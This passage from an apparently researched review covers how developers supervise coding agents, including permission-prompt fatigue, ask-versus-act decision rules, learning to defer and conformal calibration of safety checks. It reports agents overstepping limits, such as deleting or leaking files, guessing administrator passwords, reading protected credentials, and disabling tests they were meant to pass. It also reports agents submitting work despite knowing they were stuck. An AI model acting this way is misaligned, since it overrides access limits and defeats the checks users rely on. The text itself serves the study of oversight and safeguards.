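Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to skip close review, which neither calibrated trust nor habituation explains well. If their trust were calibrated, knowing of problems should make them more careful. If they were habituated, it should make little difference, because the weakened response doesn't depend on evidence. Developers who skip reviews may run into more problems, but the survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the skipping or the problems came first.

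Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the clearest sign that the inattention is specific to prompts. Habituation to prompts would explain why many developers review code carefully but not actions. They would also behave this way if they believed that bugs are much more common than harmful commands, which is probably true.

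One exception was that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to wave through four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check, which a permission prompt often doesn't.

### Prompts that hide the consequences

An approval prompt shows the command the agent proposes to run, but not necessarily what the command will do. If reading prompts rarely reveals whether an action is safe, users may learn that reading them is pointless. Their attention would then decline with experience, as it does in habituation, but the cause would be what they had learned about the prompts. Changing the prompts' colours wouldn't help these users, but describing the commands' consequences might.

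*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Some describe an agent deleting, overwriting or leaking files, and others describe an attack or weakness that could lead to such damage. The way users reviewed actions was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to support a decision. A few reports involved both.

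One of their examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks like routine installation but runs whatever code the script contains. Another is an approval request that Codex showed to a user who wanted to replace one word in a file. It listed a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, and included an option to stop asking about the editing command in future. A user would need to know shell syntax well to see that the commands changed only one word.

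In these reports, auto-approval was a factor more than twice as often as uninformative prompts. Zhong and colleagues argue that users start approving everything when they get too many prompts they can't interpret. That is plausible, but the reports can't show how often it happens, because people choose whether to publish an account, and someone who clicked yes without reading may prefer to blame the wording. The reports also don't show how many equally obscure prompts users approved without harm.

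The browser game offers a better test, because its figures count the players who blocked each command as well as those who approved it. Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. The command runs a script stored in the project, and in this case the script sent data to an outside server. Players missed the three attacks disguised this way 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code. Yet the game displayed the script's contents in the agent's history, just above the prompt, so making information available is not enough unless it is where people look.

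Uninformative prompts can't fully explain the tester experiment, because the planted command was obviously dangerous. But they could explain why testers had stopped reading by the time it appeared, if testers had learned from earlier prompts, in the study or in their own work, that reading was useless.

Clear wording helps people tell actions apart, but it doesn't stop them from approving the wrong ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions: 11 were necessary for its tasks, and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. Prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

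The 34 participants who judged every action themselves could clearly tell necessary actions from unnecessary ones, but they still approved 40.3% of the actions nobody had asked for, compared with 94.1% of the necessary ones. Some of these unrequested actions were reasonable to approve. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate for unrequested actions is still 32%, and 12 of the 34 participants let the assistant read private messages.

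Habituation is an unlikely explanation for these approvals, because 18 prompts is a short session and many of them were for actions that should have been refused. Yan's other groups make it less likely still. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved the other eight actions, and it approved 46.1% of the same unrequested actions. A third group set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average. Its rules blocked some of the unrequested actions, yet it approved 66.8% of those that reached it. If repeated prompts had worn people down, the groups that saw fewer should have approved less.

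The participants weren't developers, and a simulated day can't show how people would behave after hundreds of real sessions. But the results show that people approve things they shouldn't before habituation has had much time to develop. So some of the inattention that looks like habituation in experienced users may have been there from the start.

An experiment could separate habituation from uninformative prompts by varying the prompts' appearance and content separately. Some experienced users would see prompts that keep changing in appearance but not in content. Others would see the familiar design with an added line stating what the command will delete, send or overwrite. If changing the appearance is enough to restore users' ability to catch planted commands, they had habituated. If only the added line restores it, they had stopped reading because the prompts contained too little information.

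## When should an agent ask instead of act?

Most permission prompts concern harmless commands. An agent that could tell when it was likely to be wrong could ask fewer questions, leaving its user more attention for the important ones. How sure it should be before acting alone depends on how disruptive a question would be and how much harm a mistake could do.

### The price of a question

Let p be the agent's chance of being right about its next action. If it acts alone, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs c_w, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. If it asks, the user spends time worth c_l and, on the simplest assumption, gives the right answer. Asking is cheaper when

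c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

which is the same as

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below this threshold. The idea predates coding agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it, as when a machine that reads postcodes passes a smudged one to a clerk. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to language models that can escalate a decision to a person. They prove that this threshold minimizes expected loss if the model's confidence is calibrated.

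Suppose answering a question takes 72 seconds of a developer's time, which costs $2 at $100 an hour. If the agent gives a new file a bad name, the developer loses perhaps $4 of time changing it, so the agent should act without asking only if it is more than 1 − 2/4, or 50%, sure of the name. If a wrong command would do $50,000 of damage to a production database, that threshold rises to 99.996%. An agent that is 90% sure of both actions should name the file, because the expected cost of a mistake is $0.40, which is less than the $2 cost of asking. It should ask about the database, because acting would cost $5,000 on average.

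No agent's confidence is precise enough to apply a threshold of 99.996%. By the rule of three, showing that an agent errs less than once in 25,000 commands would take about 75,000 similar commands without a mistake. For mistakes this serious, the threshold rule amounts to always asking, which doesn't require a confidence score.

Confidence matters more when mistakes have a moderate cost. If a mistake costs $40, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. An agent that overstates its chances by 10 percentage points will act when its real chance of being right is only 85%. Acting then costs $6 on average, three times the $2 price of a question. An agent that understates its chances wastes money on questions that cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

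### Setting an error rate instead

The harm from many mistakes is hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. A developer would find it similarly hard to quantify the harm from a leaked password. A developer can instead choose an acceptable error rate and let the system decide as many cases as it can without exceeding that rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this approach with Chow's, which minimizes total loss.

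This approach is usually known as selective classification, a term that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted for any classifier that may abstain. A selective classifier has two parts. The predictor, f, gives an answer for each case x. The selection function, g, decides whether to use it: g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Two quantities describe the result:

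coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[error × g(x)] / coverage

E is the average over all cases, and the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

The simplest selection function compares a confidence score with a threshold. The table shows ten invented actions in order of the agent's confidence. Each row shows the totals if the agent takes that action and every action above it, and asks about the rest.

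| Confidence | Agent was | Questions | Coverage | Mistakes | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 9 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 97% | Right | 8 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | Right | 7 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | Wrong | 6 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 85% | Right | 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 75% | Right | 4 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 65% | Right | 3 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 60% | Wrong | 2 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 50% | Right | 1 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
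| 40% | Wrong | 0 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, showing each available tradeoff between questions and errors. With only ten actions the curve is jagged, but it still shows that confident mistakes take more questions to prevent. Asking three questions prevents two of the three mistakes. Preventing the last one, which the agent was 90% sure about, takes seven.

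Whether asking is worthwhile depends on the costs of questions and mistakes. Suppose each question costs $2. If each mistake costs $4, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 50% under Chow's rule, and the user pays $10 for one question and two mistakes. If each mistake costs $40, the threshold rises to 95%, and the user pays $14 for seven questions. Keeping the 50% threshold would have cost $82.

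All of this depends on how well the agent's confidence scores rank correct actions above wrong ones. If confidence had nothing to do with whether the agent was right, selective risk would stay at about 30% at any threshold, and ten questions would prevent three mistakes on average, whichever ten the agent asked. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were close to this. Rescaling the scores can improve their calibration but not the risk–coverage curve, because it leaves the actions in the same order.

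Image classifiers do much better. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a neural network that correctly sorted 93.5% of small photographs into ten categories, and used its highest output as a confidence score. When the network abstained on the 21% of test images with the lowest scores, its error rate on the rest fell to 0.9%. They set the score threshold for abstaining with a method that, with high probability, keeps the error rate below a chosen limit, as long as new images resemble those used to set the threshold.

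Requiring a system to make no errors can make it useless. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a system that keeps every rule consistent with its training examples and answers only where all of those rules agree. If the true rule is among them, the system never makes a mistake, and no other system with the same guarantee can answer more cases. But even when the rules are as simple as a flat boundary between two categories, the system sometimes has to abstain on everything.

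### When the person is no better than the agent

Selective classification does not model what happens after the system abstains, when someone still has to decide. Chow's rule, as derived above, assumes that this person is always right. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands, so this assumption can be badly wrong.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the system also considers how accurate the person is. One example is a model that is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. It would normally pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

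Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the goal as a joint loss, which counts the errors of the model and the person together. For each case, y is the right answer, h(x) is the model's answer and m is the person's. The deferral function r(x) is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't:

L = E[(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y]]

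A condition in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Only one of the two terms counts in each case, because either the person or the model decides it. The loss is smallest if the system defers to the person exactly when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right.

That rule treats the person's time as free. With the costs from before, and q for the person's chance of being right, asking costs c_l + (1 − q) × c_w and acting costs (1 − p) × c_w. The agent should therefore ask when

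q − p > c_l/c_w

If the person is always right, q is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule. A person who can be wrong has a lower q, which narrows the gap between q and p, so the agent should ask less often.

Suppose an agent must choose between two settings for a build tool. It is 70% sure of its choice, a question costs $2, and a mistake costs $40. The developer has never used this tool and would choose correctly 60% of the time. Chow's threshold is 95%, so an agent that ignored the developer's accuracy would ask. But asking costs $18 on average ($2 for the question plus a 40% chance of a $40 mistake), while acting costs $12. The agent should act, or ask someone who knows the tool.

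Developers often know things that the project doesn't record. For example, a developer may know that an apparently abandoned database table still feeds the billing system. Madras and colleagues allow for such private knowledge, which can make a person worth asking even when the model is generally more accurate.

#### Making the rule trainable

The joint loss is hard to train on directly because a slight change to the model's parameters usually changes none of its decisions. The number of errors then stays the same, so it can't be used to tell which way to adjust the parameters. Mozannar and Sontag replace the joint loss with a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimize but leads to the same decisions.

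Their model has one output for each possible answer and one more for deferring. Its outputs are shares that add up to 1. If s_y is the share for the right answer and s_d is the share for deferring, the loss on one case is

−log s_y − [m = y] × log s_d

Training always pushes the model towards the right answer. It also increases the share for deferring when the person got the case right, but not when they got it wrong, because the last term is then zero. After training, the system defers if the share for deferring is at least as large as the share for every answer.

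With enough data and a flexible enough model, the shares end up in proportion to the probabilities. In the build-tool example, the model is 70% sure of one setting and 30% of the other, and the person is right 60% of the time. These numbers add up to 160%, so the shares are 43.75%, 18.75% and 37.5%. Deferring gets less than the better setting, and the model acts. (This version again treats the developer's time as free, though Mozannar and Sontag show how to add a charge for it.)

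Training a limited model to answer and defer at the same time also lets it specialize. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and a person who handles the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained for overall accuracy does badly on both groups because it tries to fit both at once. A model trained jointly to answer and defer can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person.

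### What changes when the system acts

These methods were designed for separate questions with known answers, such as what a photograph shows. A coding agent makes dozens of connected decisions. If it misreads the request at step 1 of 50, it may waste the remaining 49 steps. A doubt too small to justify a question near the end of a job can therefore easily justify one at the start.

An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss gaps it would discover only while working. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from database tasks and let Claude Opus 4.6 ask for them. Its questions covered 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

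Deciding when to ask is therefore an optimal stopping problem, like deciding when to accept an offer on a house. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model keeps updating its estimate of its chance of eventually succeeding, and hands over to a stronger model when that has the higher expected payoff. In simulations, the best threshold for handing over differed from one based only on the present step. The method also failed when the estimates were poorly calibrated, which is a serious problem for agents as overconfident as those in Kaddour's tests.

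#### Right means permitted as well as correct

An agent can complete a task correctly and still take an action its user never agreed to. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls this a risk of authorization, not capability, because users rarely list everything that is off limits and the agent has to infer the rest.

In the cost rule, p must then be the chance that the action is both correct and permitted. If an agent is 99% sure that a command will work but only 70% sure that the user would allow it, p is at most 70%. Better coding ability can't raise p above that. A confidence measure that only predicts whether the tests will pass omits the chance that the user would allow the action, which the agent also needs to know.

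*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a generated thumbnail to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is reasonable. The agent should probably ask before deleting it permanently, even though it has all the facts it needs. Asking for permission is different from asking for a missing fact, and an agent may be good at one and bad at the other.

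People are also often unsure what counts as permitted. Three computer science students labelled each of Pochampally's 156 scenarios with one of four responses: act, ask permission, ask for information or refuse. All three agreed on only 79. A system that learns to defer needs a right answer for each training case, and about half of these scenarios have no obvious one.

#### A click is not a label

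Learning to defer also requires examples that show how often the person is right, but permission logs record only what the user clicked. If a company treated every click as the right answer, users would always be right by definition, and the best rule would be to ask them about everything worth the interruption. If it instead trained a model to predict the clicks, the model could be 97% accurate by approving every request.

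Checking the clicks later would help only for actions the agent asked about. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that a system observes the person's accuracy only on the cases it hands over. An agent that never asks about database commands won't learn whether its user understands them.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by having the agent sometimes ask at random. The method estimates how likely help is to improve the agent's result, and the agent always asks when the estimate is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it still asks with a small probability, say 5%. If one of these random questions turns out to be useful, the method counts it 20 times, because it represents about 20 similar cases, most of which the agent would have handled alone. The method then adjusts the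 threshold until the agent misses no more than a chosen share of the cases where help would have improved the result.

Kiyani and colleagues tested this method on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics. The method asked for help far less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when left to decide for itself, and it missed useful help about as often or less. In several of these tasks, the experimenters could check answers against a known solution, but there is rarely a way to check whether a user would have minded a command. The random questions would also mostly concern acceptable actions, and users have already learned to click through such questions.

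### Where language models draw the line

Even language models without special training must choose between acting and asking, so each has some threshold for doing one or the other. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold for eight models, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used a fifth set, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a secondary check.

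Each model first made a prediction, with a hint about how reliable it was likely to be. For example, the hint might say that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate. The implied threshold is the accuracy at which a line fitted to these choices crosses 50% escalation. Chow's rule translates it into a cost ratio, by showing how many questions a mistake would have to be worth for that threshold to be ideal:

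| Model | Implied threshold | Questions one mistake is worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No ratio is high enough |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Model size didn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than GPT-5-nano.

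The table shows that swapping one model for another may greatly change how often a company's system asks instead of acting, even if the company didn't intend that. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers hadn't yet told the models how serious a mistake would be.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. They also tried giving the models more room to reason before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost:

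| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither adding reasoning nor stating how bad a mistake would be did much alone. It seems to have needed both that information and the chance to reason about it. This is encouraging for developers, since they can state how bad a mistake would be in one line of instructions.

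Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. Qwen learned to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the penalty for a mistake, and compare the result with the penalty for escalating. It then chose correctly nearly every time, including on the film data, which the researchers had kept out of its training.

However, the hint included an accuracy figure, which was the hardest part to work out. Without it, the fine-tuned model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly from there. It still got about 84% of choices right overall, mostly because the exact accuracy doesn't matter when either a mistake or a question is much worse than the other. When a mistake was four times as bad as a question, it got only 48% to 68% right. Coding agents almost never have a figure for how likely their next command is to be a mistake.

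The tasks also had only two possible answers, and none involved code. A model's threshold for loan applications may be a poor predictor of when it would ask before changing a configuration file.

### When coding agents ask

Models also seem to ask less when they do the work than when they judge a proposed action. Pochampally tested ten models both ways, on scenarios involving files, calendars, purchases and code. Every model asked less often when it had to carry out the task with tools, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the drop may be harmless, because a model that chooses its own action can choose a safer one that doesn't need permission. Still, a company that tests a model only by asking what it would do will probably overestimate how often the model stops to ask in practice.

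How often a single model chose to act also varied by as much as 52.5 percentage points across five equivalent wordings of the same decision. Thresholds like those in *Act or Escalate?* may therefore partly reflect the prompt. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they followed the rules at least 97% of the time. For the actions a user cares most about, a clear rule is likely to work better than the agent's judgment.

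#### Missing information

Trinh and colleagues' benchmark also has 150 software tasks, adapted from real projects. Annotators removed or confused three to five essential details in each, such as the value a program should fall back on when it can't read its input. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that addressed one of these gaps. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, the share of gaps it asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant:

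| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The drop in solved tasks makes the agents look worse than they would in ordinary work, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in a typical task only 41% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is more informative, and it is low for every model. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones may ask more often.

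The GPT models usually didn't ask because they didn't notice that anything was missing, so they built on a wrong assumption. Claude often noticed but still didn't ask. In 45% of its failures to do what the user wanted, its reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, and it submitted the work anyway. Better confidence estimates might help the GPT models, but Claude's problem was that it didn't act on its doubts.

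Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a bonus at the end for the share of gaps found. Leaving the bonus aside, asking a question raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though each test used only 30 tasks.

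A relevant question doesn't help if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore examines both which details affect success and which ones users can supply, using 700 incomplete software tasks to estimate how valuable each kind of information is. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent can inspect the client's materials and ask any number of questions, but it must finish asking before it starts building. This should work for gaps that are visible in the request, such as how the client wants to run the program, but it can't help with gaps that appear only after building starts.

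#### Knowing when it is stuck

Sometimes the agent has all the information it needs, but something in its environment stops it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable repair tasks and introduced faults, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. For each fault, they defined the evidence that would show the agent that only outside help could fix it. They then tallied what eight models did after seeing that evidence.

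On average, the agents had seen enough to stop after 7.5 steps, but they made another 38.9 tool calls. In 34% of runs they continued to the 80-step limit, although they could have stopped at any time and marked the work as unverified. Some guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

Giving the agents a tool for escalating, with instructions on when to use it, made a large difference:

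| After the agent had seen enough | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that reached the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Most of each run came after the agent had seen enough, so it is less striking that all the unsafe requests Chen and colleagues detected came then too. The fall in unsafe requests is better evidence that agents take fewer risks when they have an acceptable way to give up.

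The tool also led agents to give up too early in ten runs, where they submitted an empty patch because of a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, hardly used the tool, so the researchers added a simple program that detected telltale sequences of errors and reminded the model to consider what it could still do. On a new set of tasks, the model then escalated in 42.5% of the runs that needed it, up from 16.3%. When a script fixed the fault after an escalation, the model completed 21.8% of the repairs, up from 7.6%. Its success on tasks without faults hardly changed, so the reminders don't seem to have made it give up too easily.

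The usefulness of an escalation also depends on the information it includes. Another model rated the agents' requests for help. By its ratings, nearly all explained what was blocking the work and what the agent needed, but 35.7% didn't fully describe what the agent had already changed or tested. A developer who took over in those cases would have to work that out from the code.

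## What do calibration guarantees promise, and when do they fail?

An agent that asks only when it is unsure needs a confidence threshold, and several statistical methods can set one from past cases with known answers. Some of their guarantees hold no matter how poor the agent's confidence scores are. But each guarantee describes an average over some collection of cases, and a user who is worried about the agent deleting a database needs to know which cases that average covers.

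### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee can cover calibrated confidence, selective risk or a prediction set. A prediction set is a list of candidate answers that contains a right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

| Guarantee | Average over | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities match frequencies | All cases with the same stated confidence | Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones |
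| Error rate among accepted cases stays below a limit | All cases the agent decides itself | How many cases that is, and the error rate for any one kind |
| Prediction set contains a right answer | All cases, easy and hard | How long the list is, and how often a list of one is wrong |

A low error rate among accepted actions is weak protection against rare harm. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an agent that runs everything without asking has a harm rate of 0.1%, well within a limit of 1%, even though it has prevented nothing. Protecting against harm requires a limit on the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that get through, and measuring the miss rate requires examples of harmful actions.

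### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

The image classifier that abstained on about a fifth of photographs got its threshold from a search that Geifman and El-Yaniv designed. The user supplies m labelled cases from outside the model's training data, a target error rate, and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee is false. The search has four steps:

1. Sort the cases by confidence and use the middle one's confidence as a trial threshold.
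2. Count the cases at or above the threshold, n, and the mistakes among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper bound, b, on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time.

The bound in step 3 is the value of b that solves

Σ (n choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, summed from j = 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer mistakes if the true error rate is b. With 2 mistakes in 500 accepted cases and δ′ at 5%, b is about 1.25%, three times the observed rate of 0.4%.

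Each threshold tried is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample, so the procedure splits δ equally among the log₂ m steps. With 1,000 labelled cases and δ at 5%, the search takes ten steps, and each gets a δ′ of 0.5%. Bounding the error rate at 1% then requires 528 accepted cases without a mistake, compared with 299 if the user had fixed the threshold beforehand.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ at 0.1% and tried target error rates from 1% to 6%. The error rate on new images stayed within the bound every time. At a target of 5%, the network accepted 96% of the images and got 4.9% of those wrong.

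δ concerns the luck of the labelled sample. If 1,000 companies each calibrated an agent with δ at 5%, up to about 50 of them could end up with an error rate above their bound, and they would have no way of knowing it from the sample.

### How many harmful examples does a low miss rate take?

The same formula shows how many harmful actions a company needs in order to certify an automatic check. If the check misses none of n harmful actions, the formula reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, the equation behind the rule of three. These are the numbers of labelled harmful actions needed for 95% confidence:

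| Misses in the sample | Miss rate below 1% | Miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,290 |

Only harmful actions count towards these totals. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, someone would have to label about 299,000 actions from ordinary use to find 299 harmful ones, and about three million to find 2,995. Planting dangerous commands takes much less work, but the result then applies only to commands like the planted ones.

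A good check can also fail the test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 harmful actions.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran into this shortage in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* when they calibrated a check on individual fields in an agent's tool calls, such as an email's recipient or a payment's account. Even after pooling data from six models, they had only about 91 fields containing passwords or other credentials. Certifying a 1% limit would have taken about 300 such fields, but the data supported a limit of about 3%.

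### A robot that asks when more than one option survives

An agent can also ask for help because its prediction set contains more than one option. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a system called KnowNo, in which a language model plans a robot's next step. If the robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are both on the counter, it should ask which one.

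For each situation, the model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The probability the model assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

To calibrate the system, the researchers collected N situations with known right answers. They scored each one as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so lower confidence gives a higher score. They then sorted the scores from low to high and took the score q̂ at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable failure rate. The prediction set for a new situation contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂. The robot acts if the set has exactly one option and asks otherwise.

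With 400 situations and ε at 15%, q̂ is the 341st lowest score. If that score were 0.75, every option with at least 25% confidence would stay in the set. A model that gave the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 35% would keep both and ask, while one that gave them 80% and 12% would keep only the plastic bowl and act.

This method, conformal prediction, works even if the model's confidences are meaningless as probabilities. It requires only that the new situation and the calibration situations be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the right option falls outside the set at most 15% of the time.

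That 15% covers all situations together, including those in which the robot asks. If the robot asks in two thirds of situations and its sets in those situations always contain the right option, every failure falls in the remaining third. It could then be wrong in up to 45% of the situations it handles alone.

The rate is also an average over all the calibration samples the researchers might have drawn. Ren and colleagues used a stricter ε to be 99% confident that the guarantee held with the one sample they had. With 400 situations, guaranteeing 85% success at that confidence requires aiming for about 89%.

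They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of confidence until their total passes a limit. They tuned the simpler rule to produce equally good plans:

| | Sorting food: right plan | Sorting food: steps with help | Kitchen tasks: right plan | Kitchen tasks: steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | – | 85% | – |
| No help | 41% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 87% | 81% |
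| KnowNo | 76% | 58% | 87% | 67% |

KnowNo met its targets with less help, but it still asked for help at more than half of all steps. The guarantee covers the plan, not its execution, and the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person always picks the right option when the set contains it.

### Limits on other kinds of error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from prediction sets to any loss that can only shrink as the system becomes more cautious, such as the share of harmful commands it misses. The user picks the least cautious setting at which

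(total loss on n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit and B is the largest possible loss on one case. The formula treats the next case as if it will go as badly as possible. With no misses, 99 harmful examples are enough for a limit of 1%, a third of the 299 above. The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the expected loss averages over the calibration data as well as the new case, so an unlucky sample can leave a particular system above the limit. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied a 10% limit to software that outlines growths in images of the gut, the miss rate averaged 9.9% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Many of the splits must have exceeded 10%.

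Selective risk doesn't always fall when a system asks more questions. Among the ten invented actions in the earlier table, going from three questions to six raised the error rate on the remaining actions from 14% to 25%. For losses like this, the formula can fail by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two repairs. One replaces each case's loss with the worst value it would reach at any more cautious setting, which restores the guarantee but can make the system ask far more than necessary. The other applies the same correction only to the average loss, which leads to fewer unnecessary questions, but its guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit.

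*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by testing, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its true error rate exceeds α. The method approves a threshold only if the calibration data reject that hypothesis. It corrects for the number of tests, so that with probability 1 − δ every approved threshold has an error rate of at most α, whatever the shape of the loss. If the user can say in advance which thresholds are most likely to meet this limit, the method can test them in that order, each at the full δ, and stop at the first one it can't approve. It may approve none, in which case the data don't support the limit.

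By 2026, researchers were applying these tools to language-model agents. CORA, which Rahman and colleagues discuss, applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phone apps and limits the risk of each action as a whole. Calibrate-Then-Delegate, which Kiyani and colleagues discuss, predicts how much an expert would improve the result and uses multiple testing to set its threshold.

Rahman and colleagues' own method gives each field of an action a role, such as target, credential, command or ordinary content. It then scores how much more the field resembles untrusted text, such as a web page, than it resembles the user's request. When the score exceeds the threshold set for that role, the system restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise blocks the field or escalates.

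### Estimating how often the person is right

Learning to defer needs a calibrated estimate of the person's accuracy as well as the agent's, and Mozannar and Sontag's training loss gives a poor one. In the build-tool example, an ideally trained model gave deferring a share of 37.5%. Dividing that by the other 62.5% gives the person's accuracy, 60%. In general,

person's accuracy = s_d / (1 − s_d)

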